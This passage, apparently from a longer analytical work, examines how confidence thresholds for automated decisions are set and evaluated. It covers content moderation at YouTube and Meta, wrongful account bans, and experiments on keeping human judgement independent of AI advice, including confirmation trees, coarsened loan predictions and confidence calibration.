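Any assessment of facial recognition should also count correct identifications. Police credit the software with helping to solve many difficult cases, including the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which led to more than 1,200 convictions. Investigators of the attack also collected phone location data and social media posts, so a match was only the start of the case. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of those suspects, or of violent offenders elsewhere, police would have found without the software.

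Detroit could provide better figures than most cities. Its settlement required an audit of every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or warrant followed a match, and the audit had to cover whether police had independent evidence. The department must also report its searches and leads every week and evaluate the technology once a year. But the rules don't specifically require it to count how many of the people it arrested turned out to be innocent.

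## Confidence thresholds in content moderation

A social media platform that lets software delete posts has to set a numerical confidence threshold for deletion, whereas a detective never has to write down how probable guilt must be before an arrest. The platform can also change its threshold overnight for millions of people.

### From a score to a removal

A *classifier* is a program that scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule, such as a ban on threats. The platform sets cut-off scores that determine what happens to each post. In the usual arrangement, as described in *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), software immediately removes posts it flags with high confidence. Trained reviewers judge the other flagged posts and any that users report, and the rest stay up.

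Raising the cut-off for automatic removal reduces wrongful removals, but more violations stay up or wait for a reviewer. The right cut-off depends on the rule. Leaving up a credible threat might be four times as bad as wrongly removing a harmless post, in which case removal is the better choice once the probability of a violation exceeds 20%. For a mild insult, a wrongful removal might be four times as bad as a missed violation, which raises the threshold to 80%.

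A classifier score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of a violation, so platforms have to check how often content at each cut-off actually breaks the rules. Wikipedia's volunteers can see coloured flags on edits that a classifier scores as "maybe", "likely" or "very likely" damaging. In data from TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker's *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2020), people undid about 13% of edits with scores near the lowest cut-off, 45% near the middle one and 85% near the highest.

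### A better classifier with the same error rate

Suppose a platform wants 90% of its removals to be correct. With its old classifier, it can meet that standard while removing 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them harmless. A better classifier lets it lower the confidence cut-off and remove 300,000 posts, still at 90%. Wrongful removals triple to 30,000, while the published error rate stays at 10%.

Correct removals also rise, from 90,000 to 270,000. That is nine more correct removals for each additional wrongful one, so total harm falls unless a wrongful removal is more than nine times as bad as a missed violation.

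But a fixed positive predictive value is not a fixed evidence threshold, which applies to the weakest removal and not to the average. The bell-curve model from the alarm experiments shows the difference. Assume that 400,000 of 10 million posts break the rules:

| | Posts removed | Wrongful removals | Violations missed | Chance that a post at the cut-off breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 100,000 | 10,000 | 310,000 | 78% |
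| Better classifier, same threshold | 245,000 | 13,000 | 169,000 | 78% |
| Better classifier, same 90% average | 300,000 | 30,000 | 130,000 | 61% |

If the platform kept its threshold at 78%, it would get most of the additional correct removals with only about 3,000 more wrongful ones. Lowering the threshold to reach 300,000 removals would catch another 39,000 violations but take down another 17,000 harmless posts. This is worthwhile only if a wrongful removal is less than about 2.3 times as bad as a missed violation, whereas a 78% threshold implies that it is about 3.6 times as bad. In this model, a platform with a target for average accuracy therefore lowers its evidence threshold as the classifier improves, without anyone deciding to accept weaker evidence.

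### YouTube without its reviewers

In the spring of 2020, the pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers from their normal work. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options. The company could limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more violations online, or it could let software remove videos that nobody had reviewed, knowing that some would be harmless. YouTube chose to over-remove, and for violent extremism and child safety it "accepted a lower level of accuracy".

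The figures below come from YouTube, Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Videos removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
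| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 40,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

YouTube lowered its threshold because it had lost the people who normally corrected the software, not because it had come to trust a better tool. It acknowledged that the software was sometimes less accurate than those people.

YouTube also made its mistakes less harmful, which is a good reason for a lower threshold. It generally didn't issue strikes, the penalties that count against a channel, for videos removed without human review, and it assigned more staff to appeals. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said that 44% of the removed videos had no views and more than 70% had fewer than ten, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020). Mohan took this as a sign of how quickly AI had caught them. But some of those videos would have found few viewers anyway,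 so removing them prevented little harm. By September, YouTube was returning to more human review.

### Why appeals undercount errors

The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of YouTube's removals that quarter, about double the share in the quarter before. The error rate was at least that high, because people appealed fewer than 3% of removals. If the other removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 5.7 million would have been mistakes. The true number is probably well below that, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. YouTube says its reviewers ordinarily clear millions of flagged videos each quarter, which suggests that removing flagged videos without review could produce many errors.

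Some people never appeal because they don't notice the removal, have given up on the account or expect to lose. Others appeal and lose although they are right, especially if the second review repeats the mistake of the first. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish how many complaints they receive about moderation decisions and how many decisions they reverse. Reports under the Act, such as Meta's (2025) for Facebook, can show whether an appeal is worth making. But a low reversal rate could mean a platform makes few mistakes or that it rejects valid complaints.

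Checking a random sample of removals avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who complains. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says the company has people label samples of removed content as violating or not. Two people may review the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. The labellers can still be wrong, and Meta says the measure covers only "the majority" of its enforcement actions. It is still a much better guide to wrongful removals than the number of successful appeals.

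### Meta's higher threshold

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, raised its threshold, the opposite of what YouTube did. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content", a trade-off that he said meant Meta would "catch less bad stuff". For less serious violations, Meta would also wait for someone to report a post before acting. A user's report is independent evidence, but it is often weak because people also report posts they merely dislike.

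According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of posts a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. Meta then switched off some error-prone systems, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its mistakes in the United States, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75%.

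Some of that improvement came from removing less. According to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, and removals for bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. If a platform removes half as many posts at the same error rate, it makes half as many mistakes. Social Media Today makes the same objection to Meta's later figures.

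The share of removals that were correct is more informative. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts this share at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026. The estimate for December 2024 implies 80% to 90%. If Meta measured all of these the same way, its error rate on Facebook may have halved since December 2024 or hardly changed.

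Meta tracks missed violations by their *prevalence*, an estimate of what share of the content people view breaks the rules. In the first months after the change, prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation on Facebook. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. The second increase is tiny as a share of all viewing, but it means people saw roughly 30% to 50% more violent and graphic content. Meta attributes this increase partly to a rise in sharing and partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

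SMEX, a digital rights organisation, warns that the stable figures may be misleading because Meta changed how it assesses hate speech at the same time. A post that no longer counts as a violation can't raise prevalence, however many people see it. Later figures are hard to compare for other reasons. Some rose in 2025 because Meta retrained the reviewers who label its samples, and violent content increased again in 2026, which Meta attributes to world events.

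Meta raised its threshold while its tools were improving, as some presidents did with the rules for drone strikes. In the report announcing that mistakes had halved, Meta also described language models that had begun to outperform people in some policy areas. Zuckerberg said he wanted people to be able to share their beliefs, which amounts to judging wrongful removals worse than the old threshold implied. That kind of reason can justify moving a threshold under the cost formula, whether or not one agrees with him.

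### Language models take over the reviewing

Since then, Meta has given much of its reviewers' work to language models. Under the policy in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a model takes the lead once it has consistently beaten existing systems in tests. People write the rules, evaluate the models and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. The company is also cutting back on outside contractors, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026).

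*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that language models had replaced people for about half of review requests by June 2026, and that Meta wanted to reach 90% or more for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. Meta told the newspaper that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. If the 13% refers to the share of removals that are wrong, and removals grow by about 10%, the number of wrongful removals falls by only about 4%. The gain is larger in Meta's tests on adult sexual solicitation, where AI caught more than twice as many violations as people did and had an error rate over 60% lower. If removals doubled and the error rate fell by 60%, wrongful removals would fall by about a fifth.

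The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* describes an insider's complaint that Meta's moderation models still take down harmless posts and that too few people oversee them. It also reports that Meta trains the models on its reviewers' past decisions, so they may have learned some of the reviewers' mistakes. Before deploying a model, Meta compares it with its most experienced reviewers, but this comparison won't reveal an error that both make.

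Missed violations may be even harder to notice. Meta has used language models to take posts out of the review queue when they are very probably harmless. This saves reviewers time, but if a model is wrong, the post may go unreviewed unless a user reports it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company has also begun using AI to help measure the prevalence of violations. If that AI overlooks the same posts as the AI that removes violations, those posts will stay up and prevalence will still look low.

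Automated systems can also fail for many people at once. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals.

### Wrongful account bans

Losing an account is usually much worse than losing a post, so a ban should require stronger evidence. Meta's published error rates are for removed content and don't show how often it disables the wrong account.

Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, summarises several cases from a New York Times investigation. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers until Meta flagged their accounts for fraud in March 2026. A week later, Meta rejected her appeal and told her she couldn't request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took control of them. She sent identity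 documents, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

Meta replied that its older tools, not the new models, had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, the cases are evidence of poor safeguards but provide little evidence about the new models' reliability. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for explanations of bans and human review of appeals, which shows widespread concern but doesn't provide an error rate.

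It's unclear how much human review banned users get. Meta's policy leaves the final decision on their appeals to people, but Constantin describes Hanson's rejection as automated. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* also quotes a concern that human oversight is missing, even from appeals over longstanding accounts with large followings.

In June 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, ruled on a permanent ban for the first time. *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* reports that the board agreed with Meta's decision to ban a user who had posted threats against a journalist, but found that Meta had been too slow to review two clear threats. The board wants platforms to prioritize human review of borderline appeals and to publish meaningful data on bans. Such data would make it possible to estimate whether thresholds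 for bans are too low.

Restoring a wrongly suspended account doesn't always undo the harm. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. According to Wallace, a Meta spokesman first blamed an abnormal amount of activity, such as posts and comments. A day later, he explained more fully that security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts, and that automated protections had wrongly acted against the account. The system may have correctly detected unusual activity but misclassified it.

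In *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, Ströbele Romero (2026) reports that the bans often affect queer and progressive accounts, and that critics accuse Meta of censorship. Establishing whether these groups lose their accounts more often than others would take figures on wrongful bans across all users, not just publicised cases.

During Brazil's 2026 presidential election, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting its reach, and the electoral court ordered the company to treat both candidates equally. Meta blamed technical errors and denied any unequal treatment. It told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. This extra protection makes most sense where a mistake does serious harm and is hard to reverse, as in the last days of a campaign. But a small business that depends on Instagram might also lose a lot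 if it is restricted for a week, and it has no court order to speed up the review.

### How moderators respond to flags

When people still make the decision, a flag may affect how much evidence they require. Wikipedia is a good place to test this because edits that score just above and just below a cut-off are almost the same, but only those above it are flagged. TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared such edits in 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. Moderators undid flagged edits more often, although these were hardly any worse than the unflagged ones.

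Moderators may have demanded less evidence against flagged edits, or they may just have looked at more of them. Two results favour the second explanation. The flags had a larger effect on edits by established users, which moderators would otherwise have been less likely to examine. And when a moderator undid a flagged edit, other users were less likely to restore it, which suggests the additional decisions were not careless. But those users could have seen the flag too, so their agreement isn't fully independent evidence. Overall, a third person reversed about 3% to 4% of moderators' decisions near the cut-offs.

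Professional moderators also seem fairly resistant to bad explanations. Calabrese and colleagues had 25 experienced Snapchat moderators each judge 2,400 posts. Some posts came with no explanation, some with the rule they supposedly broke, and some with the offending words marked and labelled. One post in ten was harmless, and in the two conditions with explanations, these harmless posts came with a false reason for removal.

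The explanations did not significantly affect accuracy, even on the harmless posts. Marking the words saved moderators 1.3 of the 18 seconds they usually spent on a post, while quoting the rule saved no time. Most moderators looked at the quoted rule only when they were in doubt. An earlier experiment that Calabrese and colleagues cite found that wrong explanations could change people's minds about hate speech, but its participants were crowdworkers, not trained moderators.

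In every condition of the Snapchat experiment, 90% of the posts broke the rules, so the moderators had good reason to suspect each one, with or without an explanation. The experiment therefore can't show how they would treat a false flag on a platform where most posts are harmless. Without explanations, their accuracy ranged from 73% to 92%, though some of the "errors" may be disagreements with the crowdworkers who originally labelled the posts.

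Moderators may reject a tool that raises too many false alarms. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes a model that flagged comments as toxic for the moderators of a Reddit forum. The moderators asked the researchers to shut it down because so many of the flags were wrong. The paper proposes letting moderators define the kinds of comment on which they trust the model, instead of using a single cut-off for all comments.

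Borderline posts need a different approach, because experienced moderators can disagree about them even when they have all the facts. *Venire* (2024) presents a system that uses past decisions to predict where moderators will disagree and sends those cases to a panel, so one person can still make most decisions. Moderators who tried it on real cases resolved difficult ones more confidently. However, confidence is weak evidence of accuracy, as the people who accepted a chatbot's wrong answers about films showed.

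## Experiments on keeping human judgement independent of the AI

A moderator who sees an AI's flag before reading a post can't easily tell how suspicious the post would have seemed without it. Researchers have tried to address this by collecting human and AI judgements separately, showing people less of the AI's output, and making the AI's stated confidence more informative.

### Two separate judgements and a tiebreaker

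In the *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. Every final decision therefore has the support of at least one person who wasn't influenced by the AI.

The tree can reach the right answer in three ways. If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the probabilities are:

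- first person and AI both right: h × a
- first person right, AI wrong, second person right: h × (1 − a) × h
- first person wrong, AI right, second person right: (1 − h) × a × h

If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the tree is right in 72% + 6.4% + 14.4% = 92.8% of cases. That is more accurate than the AI alone or a majority vote among three people (89.6%). The tree uses an average of 1.26 people per case, compared with 2.32 for the vote if the third person votes only when the first two disagree.

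*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with ordinary AI advice, using 41,809 decisions that 1,229 people had made in earlier studies. The 10 datasets covered tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The tree was more accurate in all 10, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 points. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with an AI that explained its answers.

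The gain came from how the two methods resolved disagreements between the first person and the AI:

| | Final answer right, person saw AI advice | Final answer right, tiebreaker decided |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, much like the participants who underused reliable alarms. A tiebreaker, by contrast, has no earlier answer to defend. By these figures, the tree gained about eight correct decisions per 100 cases when the AI was right and lost about four when it was wrong.

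Those losses matter if the purpose of human review is to catch the AI's mistakes. Tiebreakers sided with the AI's wrong answer slightly more than half the time, which suggests that people tend to misjudge the same cases as an AI. Keeping the judgements separate stops one from influencing the other, but both may still rest on the same misleading image, as when two officers approve the same face match. The tree was also better at recognising positive cases in every dataset, but better at recognising negative ones in only half of them. If false alarms cause most of the harm, higher average accuracy may not reduce total harm.

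A majority vote also doesn't apply a consistent evidence threshold. With the accuracies in the example, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that a "yes" is correct:

| How "yes" wins | If half of cases are real | If 5% of cases are real |
|---|---|---|
| First person and AI agree | 97% | 65% |
| AI and second person outvote the first | 90% | 32% |
| Two people outvote the AI | 64% | 9% |

An organisation with a 90% threshold should not act on the last of these even when half the cases are real, or on any of them when real cases are rare. It could adjust the AI's cut-off, as Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) suggest in a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*. At the strictest setting, the AI always answers "no", so both people have to say "yes" before anyone acts. In the example, two "yes" answers would be right 94% of the time if half the cases were real, but only 46% of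 the time if 5% were, so the organisation would still need further evidence for rare targets.

### What the tiebreaker costs

The tree needed a second person as a tiebreaker in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. In the five studies that tested the same people with and without AI, weak performers with a strong tiebreaker were 17 points more accurate in the tree than with AI advice. With a weak tiebreaker, they were about one point less accurate. An organisation with few experts should therefore use them as tiebreakers.

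A tiebreaker adds little when people are close to guessing. In a dataset of genuine and fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time without help and the AI was right 87% of the time. By the formula, the tree would be right about 70% of the time, so copying the AI would have been much more accurate. The tree still beat ordinary AI advice, but people who also learned how accurate the AI was scored six percentage points higher than the tree.

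A tool that is nearly always right creates a similar problem. If people are right 80% of the time, the tree is 95.7% accurate with a 99% accurate AI and only 96% accurate with a perfect one, because two mistaken people can still outvote the AI. In the companion paper, the tree was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets. With the 99% accurate AI, about a fifth of cases would need a tiebreaker, and the AI would be right in 96% of those cases, so a manager might reasonably question paying for the second opinion.

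Time pressure should harm the tree less than ordinary advice, since hurried people can't copy an answer they haven't seen, but they can still judge carelessly. Berger and colleagues combined answers that people had given separately and did not run the tree as a working procedure. In real use, the first person might try less hard because someone else will settle any disagreement, and the tiebreaker would know that the case was disputed.

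### Telling loan specialists less

Another approach is to show people the AI's output with some of the detail removed. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each made 60 decisions on simplified versions of real loan applications and earned 10 cents for every correct one, which meant approving a loan that the borrower repaid on time or refusing one that the borrower didn't.

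The specialists saw either no AI output, the AI's estimate of the probability of repayment, or only whether that estimate was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%. The 50% cut-off worked best. Specialists who saw it were 4 percentage points more accurate than with the full estimate and 6 points more accurate than with no AI. They also decided about 7% faster than with the full estimate. Simplicity alone can't explain the result, because the other two cut-offs gave equally simple messages but worked less well.

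Withholding detail about the AI's estimate can help people who give it too little weight. Suppose a specialist thinks an applicant has a 30% chance of repaying, the AI estimates 60%, and the specialist averages the two to get 45% and refuses the loan. If the AI's estimate already includes everything the specialist knows, the right figure is 60% and refusing is a mistake. If the specialist were told only that the estimate is above 50%, they might assume a typical value of 75%, arrive at 52.5%, and approve. They would approve because they couldn't distinguish this moderately good applicant from the excellent ones they would have approved anyway.

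The best cut-off comes from the cost formula for evidence thresholds. Dreyfuss and Hoong call it the AI-only boundary, the point at which someone with no other information should switch from refusing to approving. It was 50% in the experiment, where the two errors were equally costly, but would be 90% if a bad loan were nine times as costly as refusing a good borrower. They show that this cut-off is close to the best even if the designer doesn't know what each specialist has noticed. This requires that a small change in the cut-off would hardly affect who follows the message, and that the people who follow it have evidence similar to everyone else's.

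This design protects a threshold, because the organisation chooses it openly and builds it into the tool. But the threshold applies only to the AI's evidence. Suppose a specialist phones an applicant's employer and learns that the applicant has lost their job, which divides the odds of repayment by five. An applicant the AI rated at 97% still has an 87% chance of repaying, while one rated at 55% has only a 20% chance. The specialist should approve the first and refuse the second, but can't tell them apart if the tool shows only "above 50%" for both.

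The experiment couldn't measure this loss, because the specialists' own reading of the applications added nothing to the AI's estimate. An ideal specialist would have followed the AI. The improvement is therefore evidence that coarser output makes people follow an AI more often when it is a better judge than they are, but it doesn't show that coarser output helps them use evidence the AI lacks. More broadly, *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) finds that redesigning information does least to correct people's biased use of it in the decisions where that information is most valuable.

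Coarsening the AI's prediction doesn't always help, either. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that the online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found no benefit over showing the full prediction. Participants gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide those cases alone.

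People can read a binary message quickly, so this design would probably still get them to follow the AI under time pressure. But it doesn't help them decide which cases deserve a closer look, because estimates of 51% and 99% produce the same message. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests a compromise in which the tool shows low, medium or high confidence instead of a percentage.

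### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

Confidence ratings are useful only if they tend to be higher when the AI is right. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this *metacognitive sensitivity* and measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A sensitivity of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every correct answer has a higher rating than every wrong one.

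Li and Steyvers asked 110 people to watch three-second animations of coloured dots and pick the most common of four colours. After answering, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own. They then learned the correct answer. Each person did this 100 times with one of five AIs:

| AI accuracy | AI sensitivity | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
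| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People did much better when the AI's confidence ratings were informative, even though its answers were no more accurate. An AI that was right 55% of the time, no better than an unaided person, helped more than one that was right 66% of the time but gave less informative ratings. By Li and Steyvers' formula, people could have done better still. Whenever the AI was confident, someone who followed the 66% AI with a sensitivity of 0.99, and otherwise kept their own answer, would have been right about 82% of the time.

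Of these designs, this one best supports a separate evidence threshold for each case, because a user can act on a confident answer and look for independent evidence when the AI's confidence is low. But sensitivity depends only on the order of the ratings. An AI that rated its confidence at 90% for every correct answer and 80% for every wrong one would have perfect sensitivity, yet a user who took those numbers literally would still act on a wrong answer whenever 80% confidence was enough. Participants could learn what the ratings meant because they saw the right answer after every trial, but many users of real tools never get that feedback.

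Li and Steyvers deliberately kept the AI's accuracy low enough that people wouldn't follow it uncritically, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a tool that is nearly always right. In principle, good confidence ratings would be especially useful with such a tool. Suppose it makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and its users want to check enough of the least confident answers to include 90 of the errors. Under the bell-curve model that Li and Steyvers use, they would have to check about 310 answers if the sensitivity of the confidence ratings were 0.99, and about 6,100 if it were 0.76. Even a busy team could check 310 answers, but buyers can't assume that an accurate model will have such high sensitivity. Li and Steyvers found that sensitivity varied widely among language models and did not closely track accuracy.

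### When exaggerated confidence helps

Accurate confidence ratings don't help people who ignore them. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested whether exaggerating an AI's confidence would make people use its advice more. Participants answered questions such as which city a photograph showed or whether a comment was sarcastic, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their answers. Some saw the AI's original confidence and others saw an inflated version, for example 80% instead of 70% (Stanford HAI, *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, 2022).

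Inflated confidence raised accuracy by about 2% to 6%, depending on the task. The advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, compared with 64% to 73% for people without it, so most people needed to follow it more. The gains were larger on tasks where the advice was more accurate. In a repeat with British participants, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points for identifying a painting's period and 1.7 points for recognising cities.

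This is consistent with Li and Steyvers. The inflation raised confidence ratings without changing their order, so they separated right answers from wrong ones as well as before. But it worsened *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right.

Exaggerating the AI's confidence may cancel out a user's tendency to discount its advice. But someone who requires a 75% probability and takes the number at face value will act on an 80% rating when the true probability is 70%. The tool has then lowered that person's evidence threshold without their knowledge. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mislead users and say it is not currently suitable for practical use.

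They also didn't test experts or study how people adapt over time. The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants, so the results are a weak guide to how people would treat a tool that is nearly always right. If users learned that answers rated 80% were correct only 70% of the time, they might discount the ratings further, and the designer would have to exaggerate more to get the same effect. But people in the face-matching experiment relied more on the aid when they had less time, so a level of exaggeration that suits unhurried volunteers could make a rushed detective trust a weak match too much.
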